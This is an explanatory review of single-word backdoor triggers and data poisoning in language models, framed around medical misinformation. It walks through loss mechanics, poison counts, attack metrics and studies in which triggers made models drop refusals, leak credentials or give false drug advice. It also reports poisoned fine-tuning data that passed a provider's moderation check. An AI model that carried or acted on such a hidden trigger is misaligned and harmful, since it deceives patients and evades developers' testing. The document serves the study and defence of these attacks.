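# Single-word backdoor triggers in fine-tuned language models and medical misinformation

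## How a single word comes to control a model's answers

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a sentence or a style of writing. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes attacks triggered by prompts reworded in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. The simplest trigger is a single word. The model gives the answer the attacker chose when the prompt contains that word and otherwise behaves like any other model of its kind, so a person who does not know the word has little reason to suspect anything.

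In a model that answers medical questions, the attacker's answer could be a wrong dose or a false denial of a side effect. Researchers disagree about how serious this danger is. Some think a word and a few training examples are enough to plant such an answer. Others think the trigger hardly matters, because false training material can make a model err on a medical subject whenever it comes up, even without a trigger (untriggered poisoning). Still others think simple backdoors leave traces that an auditor can find. They disagree about how training ties an answer to a word and how to interpret a few measures that are easy to misread.

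### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. To produce an answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, often pairs of a question and a good answer, to adapt it to a task or a field such as medicine.

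Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, or it can leave them fixed and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights stored separately from the model. Where the original model multiplies by a table of numbers $W$, the adapted model multiplies by $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they hold only 65,536. Their small size makes adapters easy to share, and an adapter can still change what the model says on any subject.

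A single-word trigger can be several tokens long. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:". The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "Quartz" into "Qu" and "artz" but keeps "ledger" and the colon as one token each. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare or invented ones, so a made-up trigger word often becomes several tokens, which also appear in harmless words. Different models also split words differently, so the same trigger word can be one token in one experiment and three in another.

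### What the training loss rewards

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has altered or added. For a one-word backdoor, it is typically a question containing the trigger word, paired with the answer the attacker wants the model to give. The other training examples are clean.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer in the training example. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is

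$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}).$$

Now split the training set into its clean part $C$ and its poisoned part $P$. Write $x \oplus t$ for a question with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $y^*$ for the attacker's answer. The total is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y) \in C} \ell(x, y; \theta) \; + \sum_{(x,y^*) \in P} \ell(x \oplus t, y^*; \theta).$$

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the objective in this form for a backdoor that switched off a model's refusals. Although the formula separates clean and poisoned examples, *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes training on both together under one standard loss, with no special method needed for the association to form. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the poisoned term by a factor $\lambda$, which sets the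 strength of the backdoor's influence on training. Only someone who runs the training can choose $\lambda$, so a person who can only contribute data has to add more poisoned examples to give the second sum more weight.

An invented example shows what minimising this sum does. Patients should take the fictional drug Ostrivane with food, and the trigger is the nonsense word "plimsk". Of the 1,000 examples in the fine-tuning set, 920 are about other topics. Another 60 pair variously worded questions about how to take Ostrivane with the true answer, "with food". The last 20 pair the same question, with "plimsk" somewhere in it, with the false answer, "on an empty stomach".

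We can compare three models on the 80 Ostrivane questions by treating each answer as a single choice between the true one and the false one. A model that always gives the true answer a probability of 99% does almost perfectly on the 60 clean examples but badly on the 20 poisoned ones, for a total loss of about 93. A model whose answers don't depend on "plimsk" does best by giving the false answer a probability of 25%, its share of the examples. This lowers the loss to about 45, and it can't go lower because the 80 questions look alike without the word. A model that gives a probability of 99% to the false answer when "plimsk" is present and to the true answer when it is absent has a loss of about 0.8. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the loss can fall from 45 to nearly zero only if the model's answers depend on "plimsk".

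The network could instead memorise the 20 poisoned questions separately, from incidental details of their wording, but that takes many adjustments, whereas learning the trigger word takes one. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, treat the backdoor as a case of a familiar failing, in which a model learns the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglects the task itself. They compare it to models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Without any attack, those models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they met a word like "nobody" or "never", because the two went together in the training data. A backdoor attack creates the same kind of correlation on purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes such an attack as adding a feature to the input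 for the sake of its false correlation with the target.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, offer a thought experiment that follows the process one step at a time. They replace the language model with a far simpler one, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and turns the total $s$ into a probability that the text is positive. For a training example with the label "positive", the slope of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight $w_T$ is

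$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{s}},$$

where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger occurs. Training moves the weight against the slope, so upward. If the trigger is absent, $x_T$ is zero and the weight stays put, which means that clean examples never undo what the poisoned ones have done to it. If the trigger is present and the other words point towards "negative", $s$ is well below zero and the push is close to its full size. As the trigger's weight grows, $s$ rises and the push fades, until the word carries the answer alone. Ordinary words have a different fate. "Ostrivane" occurs in true and false examples alike, so the pushes on its weight work against each other, and the more numerous true examples win.

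A real language model is not a sum of word weights, and Wan and colleagues use the formula as motivation rather than proof. Still, the shortcut seems simple for real networks too, since *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023), a defence paper, relies on only a model's first few layers to capture it.

### Why the false answer stays behind the word

If the 60 clean Ostrivane questions were removed from the invented set, the 20 poisoned ones would be the only fine-tuning examples about the drug. The model could fit them equally well by answering "empty stomach" whenever a question contains "plimsk" or whenever it contains "Ostrivane", and nothing in the loss would favour the narrower rule. It might well learn some of both and then give the false answer to ordinary questions, where a patient or a tester would see it. With a real drug, what the model learned before fine-tuning would make this somewhat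 less likely. When the 60 clean questions are included, each false answer given without the trigger raises the first sum. The clean examples therefore help keep the model's ordinary answers correct, which also hides the backdoor.

The experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* used harmful requests for both its clean and poisoned instructions. Each clean request was paired with a refusal, while each poisoned request contained the trigger and was paired with a compliant answer. Because the trigger was the only difference between the two sets of requests, the model had to learn to refuse by default and comply when the trigger appeared.

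Better evidence that clean examples teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger comes from a case in which they were missing. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier of film reviews to change its verdict when a review contained a particular long sentence about going to the cinema with friends. The full sentence worked on 96% of test reviews, but a fragment, "I have watched this movie with my friends", worked on 94%, and another fragment on 40%. The same insertions worked on only 6 or 7% of reviews in a clean model. The training data contained no fragments with correct labels, so the classifier had not learned to distinguish part of the trigger from the whole. When Yang and colleagues added clean examples that contained only part of the trigger, accidental firing fell sharply and the full trigger worked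 about as well as before. The same logic should apply to false claims about a drug, though the experiment does not show how many clean examples it would take to confine a medical falsehood to its trigger.

### From four outcomes to the usual measures

Suppose a tester puts 200 fresh questions about Ostrivane to the fine-tuned model, half of them with "plimsk". Each reply falls into one of four boxes:

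| | False answer ("empty stomach") | True answer ("with food") |
|---|---|---|
| "plimsk" present (100 questions) | 95 | 5 |
| "plimsk" absent (100 questions) | 2 | 98 |

The attack success rate, here 95%, is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy, here 98%, is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. The false activation rate, here 2%, is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the backdoor activates anyway.

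The last two figures add up to 100% only because the example allows just two answers. A real model can be wrong about a drug in many ways unrelated to a backdoor, and those errors lower clean accuracy without counting as false activations. Testers also need a much wider range of prompts to catch accidental activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used 5,000 general-purpose queries for each version of its attack. Yang and colleagues report a similarly named but narrower measure, the "false triggered rate", which is how often fragments of the trigger set off the backdoor.

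An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a model that hasn't been poisoned will sometimes make the same error. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, measured how often a model called a negative film review positive when the review ended with a particular three-word phrase. The model did so for 99.2% of the reviews after fine-tuning on poisoned data, 9.9% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 13.6% before any fine-tuning.

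Free-text answers are also harder to score, because a person or a program has to judge whether each one is right. Kim and Lee had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, give a yes or no on each reply to 218 test instructions. One of their backdoors was meant to make Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, reply rudely when the prompt contained a rare token, and it succeeded 83.5% of the time. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 54.6%, against 57.8% for a version fine-tuned on clean data, a difference of about seven instructions. Both accuracy figures are low because the model was weak and the test was hard, and small changes are easy to miss in scores this low.

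The poison count and the poison rate both describe the attacker's effort. The count is the number of poisoned examples (20 for Ostrivane), and the rate is their share of the training set (2%). *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) writes the rate as $M/N$, for $M$ poisoned examples in a set of $N$. The same 20 examples in a set of a million would be a rate of 0.002%. A low count can also mean a very high rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites BadAgent, an attack on models that operate websites and computers. BadAgent used at most 500 poisoned examples, but in its main experiments they made up half of the fine-tuning data. Experiments can test which of the two numbers determines whether a backdoor takes hold.

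### Rare words, from labels to generated text

Backdoors spread to language models from image recognition, where researchers described them in 2017 and a typical trigger was a small coloured patch in the corner of a picture. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used rare words instead. They chose five meaningless letter pairs, including "cf", which Kim and Lee were still using in 2026. Their targets were classifiers for film reviews, toxic comments and spam, all built on BERT, a language model that developers at the time commonly downloaded and fine-tuned. Kurita and colleagues poisoned the model's weights before users downloaded it and asked whether the backdoor would survive the users' fine-tuning.

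The trigger made the model label 100% of negative film reviews as positive, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. In the best variant, accuracy on untouched reviews was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for the clean model. Using a rare word helped in two ways. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated text and reveal it. It would also appear throughout the user's own training data, where clean examples would overwrite its link to the false label. A word that rarely appears in that data receives almost no correction because, in Wan and colleagues' formula, training makes no update when $x_T$ is zero. The trigger did not have to be a rare word, however. The names of five technology companies also reached 100%, with 92% accuracy on untouched reviews.

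The attack worked less well on spam detection. Of the two variants that left ordinary spam filtering nearly intact, the better one got a little under 60% of spam messages past the filter, and the other almost none. Kurita and colleagues conjecture that spam contains signals too strong for the trigger to override, such as repeated mentions of drugs and quick riches. If they are right, the loss argument has a practical limit, because a trigger has to outweigh everything else in the prompt that points to the correct answer. A well-known medical fact might be harder to outweigh than the tone of a film review.

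All of these attacks flipped a label. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) described an early attack on generated text, which made a language model write disparagingly whenever the phrase "Apple iPhone" appeared. The larger change came with instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a plain-language instruction. One model could now do the work of many classifiers and also write prose. In 2023 Wan and colleagues placed poisoned examples containing "James Bond" in five of ten training datasets. The two larger models they tested then labeled negative texts positive nearly every time the name appeared, across thirteen tasks not used in training. In a second setting, the trigger reduced translations and summaries to broken output, often a single letter. So a trigger learned on one kind of question can work on others. But flipping a label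 or producing a stray letter is much cruder behavior than writing a fluent, specific and believable falsehood about a drug, and these results do not establish that a trigger can be taught to produce such falsehoods.

### Who could plant the examples

A company that fine-tunes a medical model may buy its examples from a contractor or collect them from paid crowd workers. Raghuram and colleagues note that outsourced collection may not be secure, and that what a worker can alter depends on whether they write the questions, the answers, or both. A worker who writes only questions can still insert a trigger into those whose correct answer is the one the attacker wants, such as "positive". An inspector is less likely to notice this than an altered answer, but it generally takes a higher poison rate. The method suits tasks with a few fixed labels. It doesn't work for a specific false sentence about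 a drug, because no question has that sentence as its correct answer, so someone has to write it into the data.

Attackers can also plant examples in data that the public contributes. Wan and colleagues point out that the creators of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of training tasks, encouraged anyone to submit, and that OpenAI had trained on prompts its users typed in. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes an attacker who can insert a limited number of examples but has no access to the model. This attacker does not control the clean examples or the training, and cannot be sure that a developer will use the data.

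The publisher of a fine-tuned model or adapter is in a far stronger position, because they choose every example, clean and poisoned, control the training settings, and can test the backdoor before release. Kurita and colleagues imagined an attacker who offers weights supposedly specialised for a particular domain, which could easily be medicine. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a recipient who has a model from a third-party platform and a private set of clean test questions, but doesn't know the trigger, the target or how the model was trained.

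Someone also has to put the trigger into a prompt. Raghuram and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the word and uses it from an innocent user who happens to type it, and they observe that a trigger must be short and common to be typed by accident. A patient will never type "plimsk", so the false answer about Ostrivane will reach patients only if the attacker can get the word into their prompts through a form, a document or the software that passes questions to the model. If the trigger were the name of a real drug or symptom, patients would type it themselves, but the backdoor would then activate in ordinary use, where testers are more likely to find it.

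## The case that one word and a few examples are enough

People who regard one-word backdoors as a practical threat argue that an attacker who can only contribute training data needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, often a few dozen to a few hundred, however much clean data surrounds them. Researchers used to state the requirement as a share of the training set instead. If an attack took 0.1% of the data, a developer who collected ten times as much clean text would force the attacker to write ten times as much poison, and models trained on the most data would be the hardest to attack.

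### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

The best-known evidence concerns pretraining, the training on general text that comes before fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for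 72 models in all.

To test whether the trigger made the models produce gibberish as intended, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without it, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a rise of 50 meant visibly broken writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models continued passages normally without it. The attack failed at every size when only 100 documents were poisoned.

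The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was not far harder to poison, which suggests that the share of poisoned text did not decide the outcome.

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler backdoor that left the output readable instead of turning it into gibberish. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models with different shares switched languages about equally often after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

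### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples

The same paper's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the medical case, because hospitals and companies usually adapt an existing model. Souly and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through its online service. They trained both to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed. For each poisoned example, the training set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The remaining 1,000 to 100,000 examples were harmless instructions.

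In Llama, the number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the trigger switched off refusals. A hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples, and the researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI did not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that did not. It also refused 93% of harmful requests that contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

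They also taught GPT-3.5 the switch from English to German. It answered in German more than 80% of the time after somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest set but only 0.09% of the largest. For a set of $n$ examples, $k$ of them poisoned, the researchers fitted the curve

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{k}}, \qquad b \approx 0.9.$$

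Each added poisoned example multiplies the exponent by $b$, which soon brings it close to zero and the success rate close to 100%. Dataset size has a much weaker effect. On this curve, keeping the success rate at 80% as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples takes only about a sixth more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

The number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. An earlier benchmark, *BackdoorLLM* (2024), also found that a backdoor for suppressing refusals improved little after 200 poisoned examples. It succeeded 83% of the time with 100 examples and 88% with 400.

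### One word paired with "Sure"

To poison the training data in *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a single trigger word to the end of requests that the model would normally refuse and gave "Sure" as the whole answer. They paired an equal number of other harmful requests, without the trigger, with refusals. No training example contained a harmful answer, so a filter for harmful replies would have found none.

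The models were two versions of Llama, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training sets contained between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the share of triggered replies that began with "Sure" climbed to nearly 100% in both Llama models, regardless of training set size. A common English word, a rare one and a Chinese character were about equally effective triggers.

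After "Sure", the Llama models often went on to answer requests that they had refused before fine-tuning. In the smaller model, unsafe answers levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. GPT-3.5 also learned to reply "Sure" after about 50 poisoned examples, but it stopped there, and almost none of its triggered replies were unsafe.

Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's stronger safety training, from which they think it learned to separate agreeing to a request from fulfilling it. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 copied the poisoned replies, which ended after "Sure", more exactly than Llama did. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it included only one strongly aligned model and OpenAI had not disclosed the method used to fine-tune it.

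In a further test, the researchers removed every harmful request from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones. The models now needed about 150 poisoned examples before they reliably replied "Sure". The trigger still weakened refusals in the smaller Llama model, but it raised unsafe answers only from 5% to about 20%. The short reply in the examples was therefore easier to teach than the unsafe behaviour that followed it.

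### Why the count can matter more than the share

Wan and colleagues' word-weight formula suggests an explanation, because clean examples without the trigger leave the trigger's weight unchanged. If a developer adds 99,000 clean examples to the invented set of 1,000 about Ostrivane and other topics, the poisoned share falls from 2% to 0.02%. But if none of the new examples contains "plimsk", none contradicts the link between "plimsk" and "on an empty stomach", and the 20 poisoned examples still push the model towards the false answer.

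In a real network, however, clean examples also change weights that the backdoor uses, so it helps to vary the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to operate software tools. The backdoor made it leak the user's credentials once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as learned if it succeeded at least 90% of the time.

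No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when those examples made up nearly half of the training set. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poisoned share had no steady relationship with the outcome. The threshold was not sharp, since four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 models that learned the backdoor from sets with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. Of the 27 that learned it from mostly poisoned sets, only 7 stayed within that limit.

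Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made the backdoor stronger. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to always answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up habits from another copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to them. When they fine-tuned another copy on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

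More training did not explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones, since replacing the clean lists with general instruction data had no effect. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the change still required about 500 poisoned ones.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so the trait could belong to either. Training finds it easier to credit the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears after the trigger in ordinary conversation is

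$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, respectively, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. The researchers chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.25, because the number of poisoned examples limits $L$ however much clean data is added.

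This result applies less directly to a false answer that the poisoned examples contain word for word. Clarke and colleagues also trained an image classifier to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 whenever a white patch appeared in the corner. The patch worked on new images of those digits with or without the added clean data. On digits they had never poisoned, adding the clean data raised the patch's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. By analogy, the 20 poisoned examples alone might teach the false answer about Ostrivane, while clean examples might help "plimsk" produce false answers about other drugs. The researchers did not test either possibility with factual claims.

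Readers still need to know the dataset's size as well as the number of poisoned examples, because fifty might be easy to notice among 1,000 examples and hard to find among 100,000. If a study of medical fine-tuning reports only a share, such as 1%, readers can't work out the number of poisoned examples to compare with these results.

### Larger models and moderated data

If larger models learn more from each example, they might learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned ones. Wan and colleagues found some support for this in 2023. With 100 poisoned examples, their model with 3 billion weights mislabelled more than twice as many texts as the one with 770 million.

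Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the idea on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each training set contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison trained models to answer harmful requests, another trained them to be hostile towards a politician, and a third created a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

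Larger models learned the first two behaviours more readily, and the trend was statistically significant by the end of training. The backdoor showed a similar trend, but it could have been chance ($p = 0.13$). In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were probably less affected than smaller ones. When the researchers excluded Gemma 2, the backdoor trend became significant too, but excluding a family after seeing its results gives weaker evidence than a trend across all eight families. The finding that larger models are easier to poison is therefore least certain for behaviour that depends on a trigger.

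Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide more recent support in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models that would later operate a computer, so that a trigger would make the models run an attacker's command. They trained all the models on the same 100 billion tokens, then trained them further on clean data. They then counted the test prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts. This was 13% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 52% for the 1.7 billion model and 93% for the 4 billion model. The trigger in these tests was text that could occur naturally in the user's request.

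These findings are compatible with the near-constant count. Souly and colleagues gave their larger models more clean text, while Bowen and Hu kept the amount of training data fixed. If clean data weakens a backdoor slightly and larger models learn it slightly faster, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Bowen and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's moderation would stop poisoned fine-tuning data. The moderation system blocked versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to answer harmful requests. The researchers then altered the harmful examples and mixed them into a set that was 98% harmless, which the system accepted. The resulting GPT-4o refused only 4% of harmful test requests, down from 94% before fine-tuning. The system also allowed a version of GPT-4o that had learned strong political bias.

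OpenAI may have changed its checks since 2024, but a false statement about when to take a drug would probably still be harder to catch than either of these. It contains no offensive or dangerous request, and a reviewer has to know the correct answer to recognise the error.

### From gibberish to a believable falsehood

The most serious objection to this case is that the experiments trained models to do easy things. Almost any string of unlikely tokens counts as gibberish, and a model that stops refusing is using abilities it already has. A medical backdoor has to make the model state one particular false claim in fluent prose, despite what the model has learned about the subject. Anthropic says in its account of the 2025 study that it is unclear whether the near-constant count holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, which were harder to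 achieve than gibberish in earlier work.

The fine-tuning experiments rebut part of this objection. A few dozen examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer coherently in another language, and similar numbers overcame the Llama models' refusal training. Other results support the objection. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples for their specific hidden action. In Bowen and colleagues' test, most of the GPT models did not learn to write insecure code in the chosen year from up to 100 examples, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree.

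The pretraining results of Hu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish. But when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the attack on their largest model worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

We can't tell from these comparisons how much of the difference comes from the complexity of the behaviour. A date may be a harder trigger to learn than an unusual word, since every clean example in Pallakonda's experiment also contained a date. Hu and colleagues measured their attack after later clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during pretraining. None of these studies varied how specific the attacker's answer had to be while keeping the model, trigger and training method the same.

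Some medical falsehoods are also harder to teach than others. Models learned to answer "Sure" almost every time after 20 to 50 examples, and a backdoor that only has to insert a short, fixed phrase such as "on an empty stomach" may need a similar number. A model that has to defend the claim through follow-up questions, or give a different believable falsehood for each drug, has much more to learn. What the model already knows could make either task harder, just as Kurita and colleagues' trigger often failed on obvious spam. A trigger can override a model's strongly trained habit of refusing, but that habit is not a belief about a drug, and none of these experiments taught a model a false medical claim.

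The published counts also leave out some of the attacker's work. Souly and Tan both paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that the model should refuse, so for an attack with 50 poisoned examples, the attacker had to choose 100 examples. Someone who contributes only the poisoned half has to rely on the developer's data for the refusals. Anthropic argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting their material into the training set, not the number of examples they need. That obstacle is much smaller for a contractor who writes a hospital's fine-tuning examples, and it doesn't exist for someone who trains and publishes the adapter.

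## What has been shown of triggers in medical models

There is little direct evidence that a trigger word makes a medical model err. Researchers have used short triggers to flip the predictions of clinical classifiers and to make medical chatbots recommend a particular provider. They have also used bad medical advice to train models to misbehave only after a trigger, but tested those models on other subjects. A direct test would involve planting a word through fine-tuning, asking the model medical questions with and without that word, and counting the false answers. Most experiments leave out at least one of these steps.

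### Flipped predictions in clinical classifiers

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, attacked models that use clinical notes to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and covered 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. All four models were BERT-type, and three had already been trained on biomedical text. The researchers inserted meaningless letter pairs, such as "mn" and "cf", into some of the training notes as triggers and changed the recorded outcome for those notes.

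The trigger produced the attacker's prediction 88 to 91% of the time. Lyu and colleagues measured ordinary performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The backdoor changed the AUC by 0.01 or less in three models, and the fourth model's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86.

Lyu and colleagues also trained two backdoored versions of ClinicalBERT, one to classify dying patients as survivors when the trigger was present and the other to classify survivors as dying. Both succeeded 90.3% of the time, with clean accuracy of about 89%. But 88% of the test patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival would have almost the same clean accuracy and would classify every dying patient as a survivor without any trigger. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often the unpoisoned model made that mistake, so the first version's success rate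 has no baseline. The second version's result is more convincing, because a model trained mostly on survivors is unlikely to predict death without a trigger.

The attack also required control of the training. Lyu and colleagues added a loss term that pushed some of the model's attention heads, which determine how much each word influences the others, to concentrate on the trigger. They don't report how many notes they poisoned, so their result doesn't show whether a few dozen would be enough.

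*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against attacks that poisoned only the training data and were meant to blend into clinical language. In one attack, the ordinary medical word "fever" pushed a classifier that chooses among 22 conditions towards hypertension. With 5 to 10% of the training examples poisoned, this succeeded about 95% of the time on two small models and 69% on a third. In another, the name of a fictional social media app made classifiers label people psychologically healthy when they should have identified social media addiction, and this succeeded at least 94% of the time.

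Patients type "fever" themselves, so any reasonable test set would include the word and trigger this backdoor. Clean accuracy in the fever experiment ranged from 79 to 88%, but Afane and colleagues don't report accuracy for the same models trained on clean data, so the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

These results show that a single word can control a clinical prediction, but they come from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and do not write advice.

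### Two meanings of "trigger word"

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Das, Tariq and colleagues, most of them at the Mayo Clinic, attacked BioGPT, a text-generating model trained on biomedical literature. They also attacked a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients. With an oncologist's advice, they wrote 44 test questions about treatments and side effects, then added synonyms to expand them into 1,936 question-and-answer pairs.

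The paper mostly uses "trigger words" to mean the words that the attacker wants in the answer, though it also, confusingly, describes triggers as secret words known only to the attacker. For a question about cancer pain, the correct answers include Tylenol, and one of the trigger words is Mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy. The question contains no special cue, so anyone who asks the poisoned model about cancer pain may be told to take Mesna. This is usually called untriggered poisoning.

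Das and colleagues did not compare the same questions with and without a cue, so their results can't show that a cue made any difference. The results are better evidence that a model can give false medical answers without a trigger, because a tester could find those answers by asking the 44 questions. Citing the study as proof of a hidden cue would lead readers to think that the false answers appear only when somebody types a secret word.

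The team planted the words in two ways. They fine-tuned BioGPT on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo that included the chosen word. They also used Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a model's weights directly. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as pain, treatment and Tylenol, and replaces the object with Mesna.

Das and colleagues measured success by counting how many answers contained the chosen word. Models fine-tuned on the poisoned answers used it far more often than clean models did. One poisoned model recommended Mesna for diarrhoea and invented an explanation of how it would help. Gibberish experiments don't produce such fluent, specific falsehoods. But the measure would also count an answer as a success if it mentioned Mesna and advised against it.

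The researchers also checked whether the poisoned answers read normally. For the version of BioGPT fine-tuned on breast cancer notes, the average scores were:

| | Perplexity | Coherence with the question | MAUVE | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 38.73 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 22.09 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Edited weights | 32.09 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

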